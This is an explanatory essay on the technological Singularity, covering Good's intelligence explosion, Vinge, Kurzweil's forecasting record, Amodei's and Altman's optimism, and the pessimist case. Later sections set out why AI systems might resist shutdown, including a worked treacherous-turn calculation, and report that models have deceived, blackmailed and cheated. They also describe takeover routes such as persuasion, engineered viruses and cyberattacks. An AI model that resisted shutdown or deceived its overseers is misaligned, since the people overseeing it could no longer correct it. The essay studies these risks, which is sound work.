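# Hopes and fears about the technological Singularity, and what accidents with automated machines say about them

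## What is the technological Singularity?

The technological Singularity is a supposed point at which machine-driven progress becomes too fast or too strange for people to forecast. Most writers who expect it connect it with artificial intelligence (AI). They expect engineers to one day build a machine that designs machines better than the engineers can. That machine would design a better one, and so on, with each generation taking less time than the last. This feedback loop is usually called an intelligence explosion. It would produce a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

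People disagree sharply about what would follow. Some predict abundance and very long lives. Others predict human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future, and many scientists and engineers deny that any such event is coming. Nobody has seen an intelligence explosion, so everyone argues from theory, trends or analogy. The record of accidents with automated machines is one of the few sources of evidence that might bear on the dispute. It includes accidents with machines ranging from factory robots to the AI agents of 2026, which use software tools to carry out long chains of steps with little human direction.

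### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Irving John Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

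Good assumed that the machine would explain to its builders how to control it. But nobody could trust the explanation unless the machine were already docile, so the builders would need some control over it before they had the method.

People who quote the passage often leave out the condition, as the documentary filmmaker James Barrat points out in an excerpt from his book on the subject (Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*). They also tend to leave out the paper's opening sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Barrat takes Good to have meant that humanity faced too many dangers at once, including the nuclear arms race, and needed better thinking than its own.

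Good also made an economic argument. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Barrat quotes Good as replying that a machine of ordinary intellect would be a waste of money, but that for double the cost its builders could probably have an ultraintelligent one. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

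Good's view of the outcome shifted over forty years. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that the explosion might lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, proposed founding an association to deal with the dangers. In 1998 he wrote a biographical note in the third person, which Barrat later obtained from Good's assistant. In it he said he now suspected that "survival" in his famous opening sentence should be replaced by "extinction". His reason was that nations, because they compete, cannot stop the machines from taking over.

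Turing had a similar idea before Good. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, quotes a 1951 statement in which Turing expected thinking machines to surpass human powers before long and, at some stage, to take control. Good added the idea of the loop, in which machines speed up the making of better machines.

### Vinge and the end of the human era

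Good did not use the word "singularity". The mathematician John von Neumann had used it in a conversation that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958, but he seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind. The present meaning comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

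Vinge saw four ways for superhuman intelligence to arise. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent, or a large computer network and its users might do so together. Links between people and computers might grow so close that the users themselves count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He called improving human minds through technology intelligence amplification, and thought it was probably an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI.

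Vinge expected the change to be fast by analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection allows, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out possibilities in their heads. A mind that ran such trials at far higher speed would outpace humans roughly as humans outpace other animals. Vinge therefore described the Singularity as a point where people must discard their old models of the world. He thought science-fiction writers had felt this first. When they tried to extrapolate carefully, they ran into "an opaque wall across the future", and the wall was moving closer.

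Vinge thought that nobody could prevent the Singularity, if it is possible at all. Every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against it only ensures that somebody else gets there first. He was equally doubtful that people could keep a superhuman machine confined. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by keepers who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set them free. He thought building rules into the machine's mind was no better, because rules strict enough to work would make it less able than unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

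Vinge thought that if the Singularity could be neither prevented nor confined, it could be "pretty bad". Physical extinction was one possibility, and it might not be the most frightening. He pictured minds of roughly human ability serving as components in larger systems. Some of these minds would be so single-minded that people of his day would have put them in a mental hospital.

The same essay also describes a best case, in which humans become their own successors, those who choose to stay as they are receive kind treatment, and people can live about as long as the universe lasts. Even this did not wholly comfort Vinge. He thought a mind that never grows would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, while one that does grow might eventually feel little kinship with the person it had been. He had hoped to conclude that intelligence amplification would be clearly safer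 than AI, but he could not, because humans are shaped by millions of years of deadly competition and a creature built from scratch might be more benign.

He also took seriously the chance that none of this would happen. In that case, he wrote, hardware improvements would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would fail to automate the design work behind them. People would own very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up", and progress would end in what looked like a golden age.

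### Three ideas under one name

The word "Singularity" now covers at least three claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted them in a short essay on the schools of Singularity thought and gave each a modest version and a strong one (Yudkowsky, 2007).

Accelerating change is the claim that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change in a lifetime. The strong form of the claim is that technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can date future inventions fairly precisely. Its best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicts that the Singularity will happen in 2045.

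The event horizon view of the Singularity is named after the boundary around a black hole, past which an outside observer can see nothing. Humans have produced all technical and social progress so far, so a future made by smarter minds would differ in kind from the present. The strong version of this view is that nobody can predict such a future at all, much as nobody can predict a chess computer's moves without playing at its level. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Vinge.

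In the intelligence explosion that Good described, intelligence produces technology, which in turn improves intelligence. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process accelerates until it reaches physical limits.

Yudkowsky observed that the modest versions support one another, while the strong versions tend to conflict. A forecaster who extends today's computing trends to 2099 assumes that superhuman minds will be predictable and will not speed up the trend. Anyone who accepts the strong form of the event horizon must give up such forecasts. Vinge's essay shows how easily the three ideas are conflated. He took his date from the steady improvement of hardware, his mechanism from Good, and his conclusion from the failure of forecasts.

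In *The Singularity Controversy*, Amnon Eden (2016) named superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity (a sharp break in human history) as the elements that careful accounts of the Singularity share. A person can accept some of these and reject the rest. Eden gives the example of the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence but sees no reason to rank it above earlier leaps in complexity.

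The same distinctions apply to public statements from 2026. Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the world is now in the singularity, and he also described one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. His claim is about accelerating change. It is compatible with an intelligence explosion, but it does not assert a horizon beyond which forecasts fail.

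### The loop as an equation

A simple growth model makes the disagreement about Good's loop easier to see. Let I stand for the capability of the best AI systems and t for time in years, and suppose that

dI/dt = c·I^r

The left side is the speed at which capability grows. The constant c sets the general pace, and the exponent r measures how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. If r is 0, capability does not speed up research and grows at a constant speed. Doubling capability doubles the speed of progress if r is 1 and quadruples it if r is 2.

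If I starts at 1 and c is 0.1 a year, the solution is I = (1 + 0.05t)² for r = 0.5, I = e^(0.1t) for r = 1, and I = 1/(1 − 0.1t) for r = 2.

| Strength of feedback | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.25 | 4.00 |
| r = 1 | 1.11 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 | 7.39 |
| r = 2 | 1.11 | 2.00 | 10.00 | infinite | no value |

With r = 0.5 growth continues, but each doubling takes longer. The first takes a little over eight years and the second nearly twelve. With r = 1 capability doubles every seven years or so forever, which is the exponential growth of accelerating change. With r = 2 the first doubling takes five years, the next two and a half, and the next one and a quarter, and the curve reaches infinity in year ten. With any r above 1 the curve reaches infinity in a finite time, though this may take long, such as a hundred years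 at r = 1.1.

The first column of the table shows that the three curves differ by only about 1% after one year. An observer at that stage could hardly tell whether the world was heading for an explosion or for a slow decline in growth.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Marcus Hutter (2012), a computer scientist at the Australian National University, reserves the word "singularity" for infinite change in a finite time. He repeats an argument of Yudkowsky's that works exactly like the model with r = 2. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the research. Two years after they reach human level, their speed doubles. They then do the next two years of research in one calendar year, and their speed doubles again. The next doubling takes six months, and the one after that takes three. If this continues, infinitely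 many doublings fit within four years.

The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that research needs only thinking time. Experiments and building chip factories also take time. A single r combines feedback loops with different delays into one number. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates them into three: AI systems may improve AI software, chip design, or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays and will probably run without people first, while chip production has the longest delays and will probably come last. If feedback from software alone is too weak for an explosion, feedback from software and chip design together might still be strong enough.

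Hutter expects the laws of physics to rule out infinite growth, though he adds that present computers are so far from the physical limits that there is still enormous room for growth. He also warns against treating speed as intelligence. Vinge had made the same point, doubting that a dog's mind run at very high speed for a thousand years would produce any human insight.

The model illustrates the dispute but doesn't settle it. Optimists, pessimists and doubters could agree on every fact about the present and still disagree about r. We can't use the model to find the value of r, to determine whether r stays constant as the easy discoveries run out, or even to establish that one number can measure capability. Researchers have begun to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, which is the most direct evidence on the matter. Yudkowsky, who believes in the explosion, discussed its growth rates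 at length in a later paper and still called the subject an open problem.

### Speed and outcome

The transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence is called takeoff. A hard takeoff lasts days or months, while a soft takeoff lasts years or decades. Eden found some accounts in which takeoff lasts a few hours and others in which it lasts several decades.

The growth model illustrates how long the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence might take. If we arbitrarily set human-level AI at I = 10 and superintelligence at I = 100, and keep the same c, the transition takes about eleven months with r = 2, 23 years with r = 1, and about 137 years with r = 0.5. A large enough c would make the transition quick for any of these values of r. An intelligence explosion also doesn't have to be sudden. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers one very likely but predicts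 a slow takeoff.

Economic growth has sped up sharply twice before, which is a loose precedent for another jump. Hutter reports estimates by the economist Robin Hanson that the human economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution. Hanson argues that if superhuman machines brought a jump of similar size, the economy might double in a month or even a week. Growth at that rate would still be finite, and two earlier jumps are weak evidence for the size of a third.

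The speed of a takeoff does not determine whether it turns out well. People could gradually lose control in a soft takeoff, and a hard one could go well if the machines had the aims that Good wanted for them in 1959. But a soft takeoff would give people years to notice and repair faults, whereas Vinge expected the decisive event to surprise perhaps even the researchers who caused it.

Predictions about the Singularity also depend on who becomes superintelligent. Eden observes that accounts in which machines become superintelligent are often dystopian, while those in which enhanced humans do are usually utopian, and that newspapers confuse the two. Some hopeful and fearful predictions therefore do not conflict, because they describe different events.

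### Heaven, Hell and Prevail

In *Radical Evolution* (2005), the writer Joel Garreau grouped these positions into three scenarios, which he named Heaven, Hell and Prevail. He considered genetics, robotics, information technology and nanotechnology together and called them the GRIN technologies.

In Heaven, as Garreau describes it in Communications of the ACM, people conquer pain, ignorance and even death. Kurzweil represents this scenario. Bill Joy, the former chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, represents the opposite one, Hell. According to Nova (2005), in *Joel Garreau on human enhancements*, Joy accepts the same exponential curve as Kurzweil but fears where it leads. The optimistic version of Hell is the end of the human species within 20 to 25 years, and the pessimistic version is the end of all life on Earth. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual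 reality, represents Prevail. *Odysseans of the Twenty-First Century*, a review of the book, summarizes Prevail as the prediction that people will muddle through basically intact, as they did in past technological upheavals.

Nova notes that Heaven and Hell are both forms of technological determinism, in which the curve of technical change determines what happens to people. Prevail rejects that assumption, so it fits the doubters less well than it first appears to. A person may expect very fast technical change and still believe that people will steer it.

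The map is also inexact about fear. In Garreau's Hell, madmen or fools gain the power of the new technologies. Good and Vinge worried instead about a machine that its makers cannot control, which could go wrong even if nobody is mad or wicked.

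## Why do some expect the Singularity to go well?

Optimists expect an intelligence explosion to bring very large benefits to humanity, such as the end of most disease, but their reasons differ. Ray Kurzweil relies on a supposed law of technological history. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, estimates how much extra intelligence would speed up each field of research. Sam Altman of OpenAI argues largely from experience so far, saying that AI has become very capable and daily life has changed less than people expected.

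### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil argued that technology advances exponentially because people use each generation of tools to make the next, a pattern he calls the law of accelerating returns. The science writer Adam Becker retraces the argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter that shares its title with an essay by Amodei. Pottery furnaces made smelting possible, and smelting led to bronze and steel tools. Engineers now use computers to design better computers. Kurzweil believes the law also holds for biological evolution, which took billions of years to produce the first cells but only hundreds of thousands to produce *Homo sapiens*.

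Kurzweil claims that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress instead of 100. He gets roughly this figure if the rate of progress doubles every ten years. Measured at the rate in the year 2000, the first decade then brings 20 years of progress, the second 40, and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. This sum applies the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is closer to 15,000. The last two decades supply three-quarters of the progress, so the claim depends heavily on the doubling continuing to the end of the century.

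Kurzweil's two best-known dates come from the same reasoning. As Fortune (2026) summarizes the 2005 book, AI reaches human-level intelligence around 2029, and humans and computers essentially merge around 2045. Between those dates, AI systems design better AI systems, as in Good's loop. Kurzweil expects people to connect their brains to the machines until most human intelligence is non-biological. He regards pacemakers, artificial limbs and phones as early steps toward this. He says that poverty and disease will be gone after the merger and people will live as long as they want. His sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), keeps both dates.

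The merger Kurzweil expects could also address the problem of control, because if people become the superintelligence, there is no separate machine to turn against them. Vinge had considered the same route but could not conclude that it was safer, since enhanced humans would keep their competitive instincts.

The evidence for the law is a list of milestones that come closer together over time. It took five thousand years to get from the horse-drawn cart to the car, and less than a century to get from the car to the Moon. Becker objects that this pattern may arise because people know many recent inventions and few ancient ones, which makes almost any list look crowded near the present. He also notes that Kurzweil's list leaves out gunpowder, Newtonian physics and the railway, which do not fit the curve. Kurzweil replies that he found the same trend in milestones chosen by fifteen other sources.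 This only partly answers the objection, because the people who compiled those lists also look back from the present.

Computer chips are better evidence for Kurzweil, because engineers can count transistors. The number on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, a trend known as Moore's law. But economists at Stanford and MIT found that keeping up this pace took about eighteen times as much research effort by 2014 as it had in 1971. Chip makers achieved steady growth by adding more and more money and people, which looks more like diminishing returns than accelerating ones.

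Kurzweil accepts that progress in any single technology follows an S-curve, rising steeply and then flattening as the technology reaches its limits. But he argues that a new technology takes over each time, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes, so the overall trend stays exponential. Becker answers that nothing guarantees a successor will arrive on time. In 2005 Kurzweil expected carbon nanotube computers to replace silicon chips around now, and they have not. The top speed of human travel also rose through a series of new technologies, from steam trains to rockets, but then stalled for half a century after Apollo 10 in 1969.

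Kurzweil's route to human-level AI has fared badly too. He expected engineers to copy the brain's software from ever sharper scans, but according to Becker, the best non-invasive scans of living brains were not appreciably sharper in 2024 than in 2000. Kurzweil's date of 2029 has held up better, and may turn out to be roughly right for reasons he did not foresee. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that if current trends continue, AI will surpass humans at essentially everything within a few years. Amodei sells AI systems and has reasons to think highly of them, but his estimate does not depend on brain scans.

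### Kurzweil's forecasting record

Kurzweil has made enough dated predictions for others to check, which is rare among futurists. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described life in 2009 in detail. The science journalist John Rennie reports in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* that Kurzweil later counted 108 predictions and judged 89 entirely correct. Kurzweil called another 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. He considered three of the remaining six partly correct, two about ten years early and one wrong.

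Independent assessors were much less generous. Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group of volunteers, recruited through the website Youtopia, also rated them. Volunteers later did the same for Kurzweil's 1999 forecasts about 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results. The engineer Dan Luu checked a widely repeated claim that 86% of Kurzweil's predictions had come true. He went through the Wikipedia list that one of Kurzweil's admirers had cited for this figure and found that 7% of the predictions on it were accurate.

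| Who scored | Forecasts | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil himself | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Volunteers, as reported by Slashdot | for 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% | not given |

The scores differ partly because many of the forecasts are loosely worded. In 2005 Kurzweil said computers would disappear by 2010. Rennie points out that this is false if taken literally. If it only means that small devices would take over some of a computer's work, it was already true in 2005, when people carried smartphones. Kurzweil also forecast that translation software would be "commonly used" in phone calls, and defended this by pointing to apps released at the end of 2009.

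These percentages don't show how well another informed person would have done. Anyone can score 100% by predicting that the sun will rise, but being right even a third of the time deserves credit when each prediction names a specific invention and its year. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster with very poor judgment of his own accuracy.

The kind of mistake matters as much as the number, because the optimistic vision promises most in biology. A commenter who had graded the forecasts for 2009 wrote under Armstrong's post that Kurzweil did much better on software than on hardware and biology. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to life expectancy every year, so that people could in effect keep postponing death. Luu found that Kurzweil had based this on a gain of almost half a year per year, when the actual gain was about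 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029.

### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) makes a more limited claim and supports it field by field. It describes what he calls powerful AI, which is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone on tasks that take weeks, and can control laboratory equipment through a computer. It would run as millions of copies, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei sums this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what it would achieve in its first five to ten years.

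He rejected the idea that such a system would transform the world within days, which he calls "the Singularity". He also rejected the opposite idea that extra intelligence would add little. Economists use the term marginal returns for what one more unit of labour or capital adds to output. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei proposed asking the same question about intelligence, and he listed five things that limit its returns:

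- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow and animals age at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose among them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people slow many changes down.
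- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum of energy.

Amodei expects these limits to be strict at first and, except for the physical laws, to loosen later. For example, a clever enough researcher might find a way to use cells in a dish for experiments that now require a live animal.

He thinks AI would greatly speed up biology because a few discoveries drive most of its progress. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, accounts for over half of all progress. The same small group of researchers often makes several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Since most such discoveries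 don't depend on each other, many copies of an AI could pursue them at the same time.

Amodei guesses from this that powerful AI could make discoveries at least ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He doubts that anyone could fit a century into one year, because some experiments must follow one another and equipment takes time to build. Clinical trials worry him less. He argues that they are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months.

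If Amodei is right, medicine could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer deaths by 95% or more, and cure most mental illness. The human lifespan might double to 150 years. He notes that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75. That precedent is weaker than it looks because much of the gain, as he acknowledges, came from preventing deaths in childhood, while another doubling would require slowing ageing.

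Amodei wrote little in the essay about what happens if the AI geniuses build better ones. He thought they probably would, but that diminishing returns would keep the effect smaller than people imagine. In January 2026 he gave this feedback loop more weight, writing that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and that within one or two years a generation of AI might build the next without human help. His forecast of five to ten years for biology is for a world where AI stays near the level of the best humans for some time.

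### A singularity that feels ordinary

Altman (2025), in *The Gentle Singularity*, wrote that humanity is "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff has started. He means something closer to a point of no return than to a limit on prediction. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, takes the event horizon as the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Altman still made predictions about what lay beyond it, expecting AI systems that reach new insights in 2026 and perhaps robots that do useful physical work in 2027.

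Altman's argument rests on several feedback loops. AI speeds up AI research, and the money people earn with AI pays for more computers. Robots could eventually build the factories and data centres that produce more robots and computers. He nevertheless expects this to feel fairly ordinary, because people get used to each wonder and start asking for the next. Someone amazed that AI can write a good paragraph soon wonders when it will write a good novel. McKay describes this in *Sam Altman says the Singularity is Here, and it's Disappointingly Boring* as a singularity that arrives almost imperceptibly.

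The mathematics supports part of this. An exponential curve has no point at which it takes off, and from any position on it, the past looks flat and the future steep. But for the same reason, a calm present is weak evidence that the future will be calm. The growth curves in the previous section also looked nearly identical at first.

Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) mocks Altman's essay for treating AI as "all upside". This is partly unfair, because Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear and says that developers must solve alignment first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a more serious complaint in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He thinks Altman is trying to reassure readers that things will be fine when, by default, they will not be.

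### What the optimists assume

The hopes of all three authors will be met only if intelligence can solve hard problems such as disease, people keep directing the machines, the gains spread, and society adapts about as fast as technology changes.

The best evidence against easy progress on disease is that discoveries have been getting harder. The study of chips by economists at Stanford and MIT also covered the whole economy, and Becker reports its conclusion that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. If the same rule holds in biology, then after a century's worth of progress each further step would take about 200 times as much effort as today, because 100 years contain nearly eight doublings. To fit that century, the top of Amodei's range, into ten years, the field would also have to move ten times as fast, so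 by the end it would need about 2,000 times today's effort. Fifty years of progress in ten, the bottom of his range, would require only about 70 times today's effort.

Optimists can reply that AI would supply the research effort, in the form of millions of fast copies. This is a good reply for work that only requires thinking, but it is weaker for experiments, because extra researchers cannot make a mouse age faster. Amodei hopes that better cell experiments and simulations will replace some of the waiting, but nobody yet knows how much.

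The optimists offer the least support for their premise that humans will stay in control. In his 2024 essay, Amodei describes the world if everything goes right. He assumes that AI will have the right aims, and notes that the discussion would otherwise return to risks. In his 2026 essay, he reports that AI systems have deceived, blackmailed and cheated, and that training them is more like growing something than building it. He still rejects the claim that powerful AI will inevitably seek power over people, which he considers a loose conceptual argument that people mistake for proof. In his experience, AI models pick up many human-like motives from their training texts and do not pursue a single goal at any cost. This is a reason to doubt that disaster is certain, but it does not show that AI will be safe, and Amodei himself calls the risk real and hard to address.

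The spread of benefits depends on politics and money as well as invention. Income per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and many people still lack treatments that already exist. Amodei is less confident about this than about biology. He is encouraged by the eradication of smallpox and the spread of mobile phones across Africa without charity, and he guesses that about half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. His "dream scenario" for the developing world, which he says will not happen by default, is economic growth of 20% a year. At that rate, an income of $2,000 per person would grow to about $12,400 in ten years if the population stayed the same. Altman proposes making superintelligence cheap and widely available once developers have solved alignment, which requires the companies that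 own it to give up much of their advantage.

Altman points out that people have adapted to every earlier technology and found new things to do. He also expects rapid growth to pay for policies that are unaffordable today. But people can get used to a technology without governing it well, and voters, courts and parliaments still work at roughly the speed they always have. Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy or peace. It could help autocrats with propaganda and surveillance at least as much as it helps dissidents. He wants a coalition of democracies to gain the lead in AI and share its benefits with countries that join them, though he admits this would be very difficult.

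The consequences would differ depending on which premise is false. If disease is hard to cure even with superhuman intelligence, the benefits will be smaller and later than the optimists hope. If the gains do not spread, only a minority will enjoy them. If people lose control of the machines, there may be no benefits for anyone, even if the other premises are true. The premise about disease also bears on this risk, because the more intelligence can achieve, the more good or harm a superintelligence could do, depending on how it is directed.

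### Hope and fear in the same author

Some of the best-known writers on the Singularity are both optimists and pessimists. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the fear of AI widely known with *Superintelligence* (2014). Ten years later, in *Deep Utopia*, he imagined that everything had gone well and asked what people would live for in a "solved world". Machines would do all the paid work and be better than people at most other things, so even exercise, study and much of parenting would lose their practical point. Bostrom thinks life could still be good. People would have pleasure and rich experiences, do things for their own sake, set themselves challenges as players do in a game, and keep up traditions and relationships in which no machine could replace them. He examines whether the future that optimists promise would be worth having, but does not argue that it is likely.

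Amodei published his second essay fifteen months after the first. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, dates it to January 26, 2026, and recommends it more for its remedies than for its warnings. In it, Amodei compares humanity to an adolescent about to receive enormous power who may not be mature enough to use it. He asks readers to picture his country of geniuses as a real country of 50 million people, and he lists what a national security adviser should fear from it. The country might have hostile aims. Terrorists might use its inhabitants to cause destruction, or a dictator might use them to seize power. Even if the country were peaceful, it could put huge numbers of people out of work, and the speed of change could itself be destabilizing.

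He stands by the hopes of 2024. He writes that if people act decisively and carefully, "our odds are good", and that a much better world lies on the other side. In September 2026 he called on the industry to slow down. That call is consistent with believing in the benefits, since delaying them by a few years is a small loss compared with never getting them. Patients who would die in the meantime have reason to disagree.

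## Why do others expect a catastrophe?

Many pessimists agree with the optimists about how much a superintelligence could do but disagree about who would direct it. They expect an intelligence explosion to end, by default, in human extinction or a permanent loss of control, even if everyone involved means well.

### From Joy to Yudkowsky and Soares

Bill Joy, who represents Hell in Garreau's scheme, explained his fears in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a Wired essay from April 2000. He traced them to a conversation with Kurzweil in 1998, which made him think that intelligent robots might be only decades away. Joy was especially afraid of inventions that copy themselves, such as engineered viruses or tiny robots, because they could keep multiplying, whereas a bomb goes off once. A small group could also make them without the rare materials and large factories that nuclear weapons require.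 Joy asked scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom shifted attention from the people who hold a technology to the machine itself. His best-known example is a system told to produce paperclips. It turns the whole galaxy into paperclips, because nothing in its goal gives it a reason to stop. *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a critical review of the book by Ernest Davis (2014), recounts why asking for exactly one million would not help. The machine would make the million and then use up everything else checking its count.

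Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the fear to today's neural networks in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Scripps News reports in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that Soares means this literally and considers it the most likely outcome. Good's hopes depended on the machine being docile, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that anyone knows how to build such a machine.

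### The argument in four claims

Bostrom's case and that of Yudkowsky and Soares differ in detail, but both rest on four claims:

1. A system can be highly intelligent and have almost any goal.
2. Most goals give a capable system a reason to gain resources and to stop people from switching it off.
3. Training does not reliably give a system the goal that its developers intend.
4. A system far more capable than humanity would win a conflict with it.

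If all four are true, a superintelligence would probably have a goal that nobody chose, a reason to take control and the ability to do it.

### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that intelligence can serve almost any goal. It rests on an old distinction between knowing how the world works and wanting it to be a certain way. A chess program, for example, searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the same search finds the worst moves as skilfully as it found the best.

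Some philosophers reject the thesis because they believe that moral truths exist and that a sufficiently rational mind would feel bound by them. Even if the thesis is true, it is only about which minds are possible, and engineers will build a tiny fraction of those. Amodei observes that AI models pick up human-like motives from their training texts, which is a reason to expect something less alien than a paperclip maker. The thesis therefore removes the hope that a very clever machine would automatically be good, but it does not make a bad one likely.

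### Reasons to seek power

A machine whose goal is to cure cancer and one whose goal is to make paperclips both need electricity, computers and time. Neither will succeed if somebody switches it off. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

A small calculation shows why the reasoning appeals to people. Suppose that a system can bring about any of 100 outcomes if it keeps running, but only one other outcome if people switch it off. If its favourite outcome is equally likely to be any of the 101, it prefers to keep running in 100 cases out of 101.

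The argument's weak point is its assumption that goals are random. Developers train systems to do what people ask and then stop, and they can reward a system for accepting shutdown. The argument also applies only to systems that plan ahead and act to bring about results in the world. This limit is less reassuring than it used to be, because companies now train AI agents to pursue long tasks.

A system's reason to resist shutdown can also be too weak to act on. Suppose a system cares only about finishing a task, and there is a 5% chance that people will switch it off first. Successful resistance would remove that risk, but a failed attempt would guarantee shutdown. If resistance fails 90% of the time, the system does better by cooperating. If it becomes so capable that resistance fails only 1% of the time, it does better by resisting, although its goal hasn't changed. Good behaviour by a weak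 system is therefore poor evidence about what a strong one would do, a problem Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

### What training instils

Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument mainly on how developers make AI systems. Engineers adjust billions of numbers in a neural network until its outputs score well. They don't write its goals, and they can't easily read its plans from those numbers. In *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, International Business Times summarizes their book's argument that such networks are "grown" and that the goals specified in training will stop mattering once a system can rewrite itself.

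Many goals would produce the same behaviour during training. A system might want to help people, or it might want the approval that helping brings, and these goals would lead to different behaviour only in new situations. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that spread genes, but people ended up wanting sweet food and sex, and later invented artificial sweeteners and contraception.

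The comparison is imperfect because natural selection had no aim and could not test its products for unwanted motives, while developers can examine a model, change its training and try again. Amodei's reports of deception and blackmail show that training sometimes fails, but the same kinds of models usually do what people ask. This rough match between what people want and what models do may be enough for an assistant whose mistakes people can correct, but pessimists argue that it would not be enough for a system that nobody can correct.

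### Would a superintelligence win?

Humans dominate other animals through intelligence rather than strength, and pessimists expect a superintelligence to dominate humans in the same way. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, lists persuasion, engineered viruses and cyberattacks among the weapons it could use. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project imagines an AI tricking a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Soares suggests it might use an automated laboratory instead of a person.

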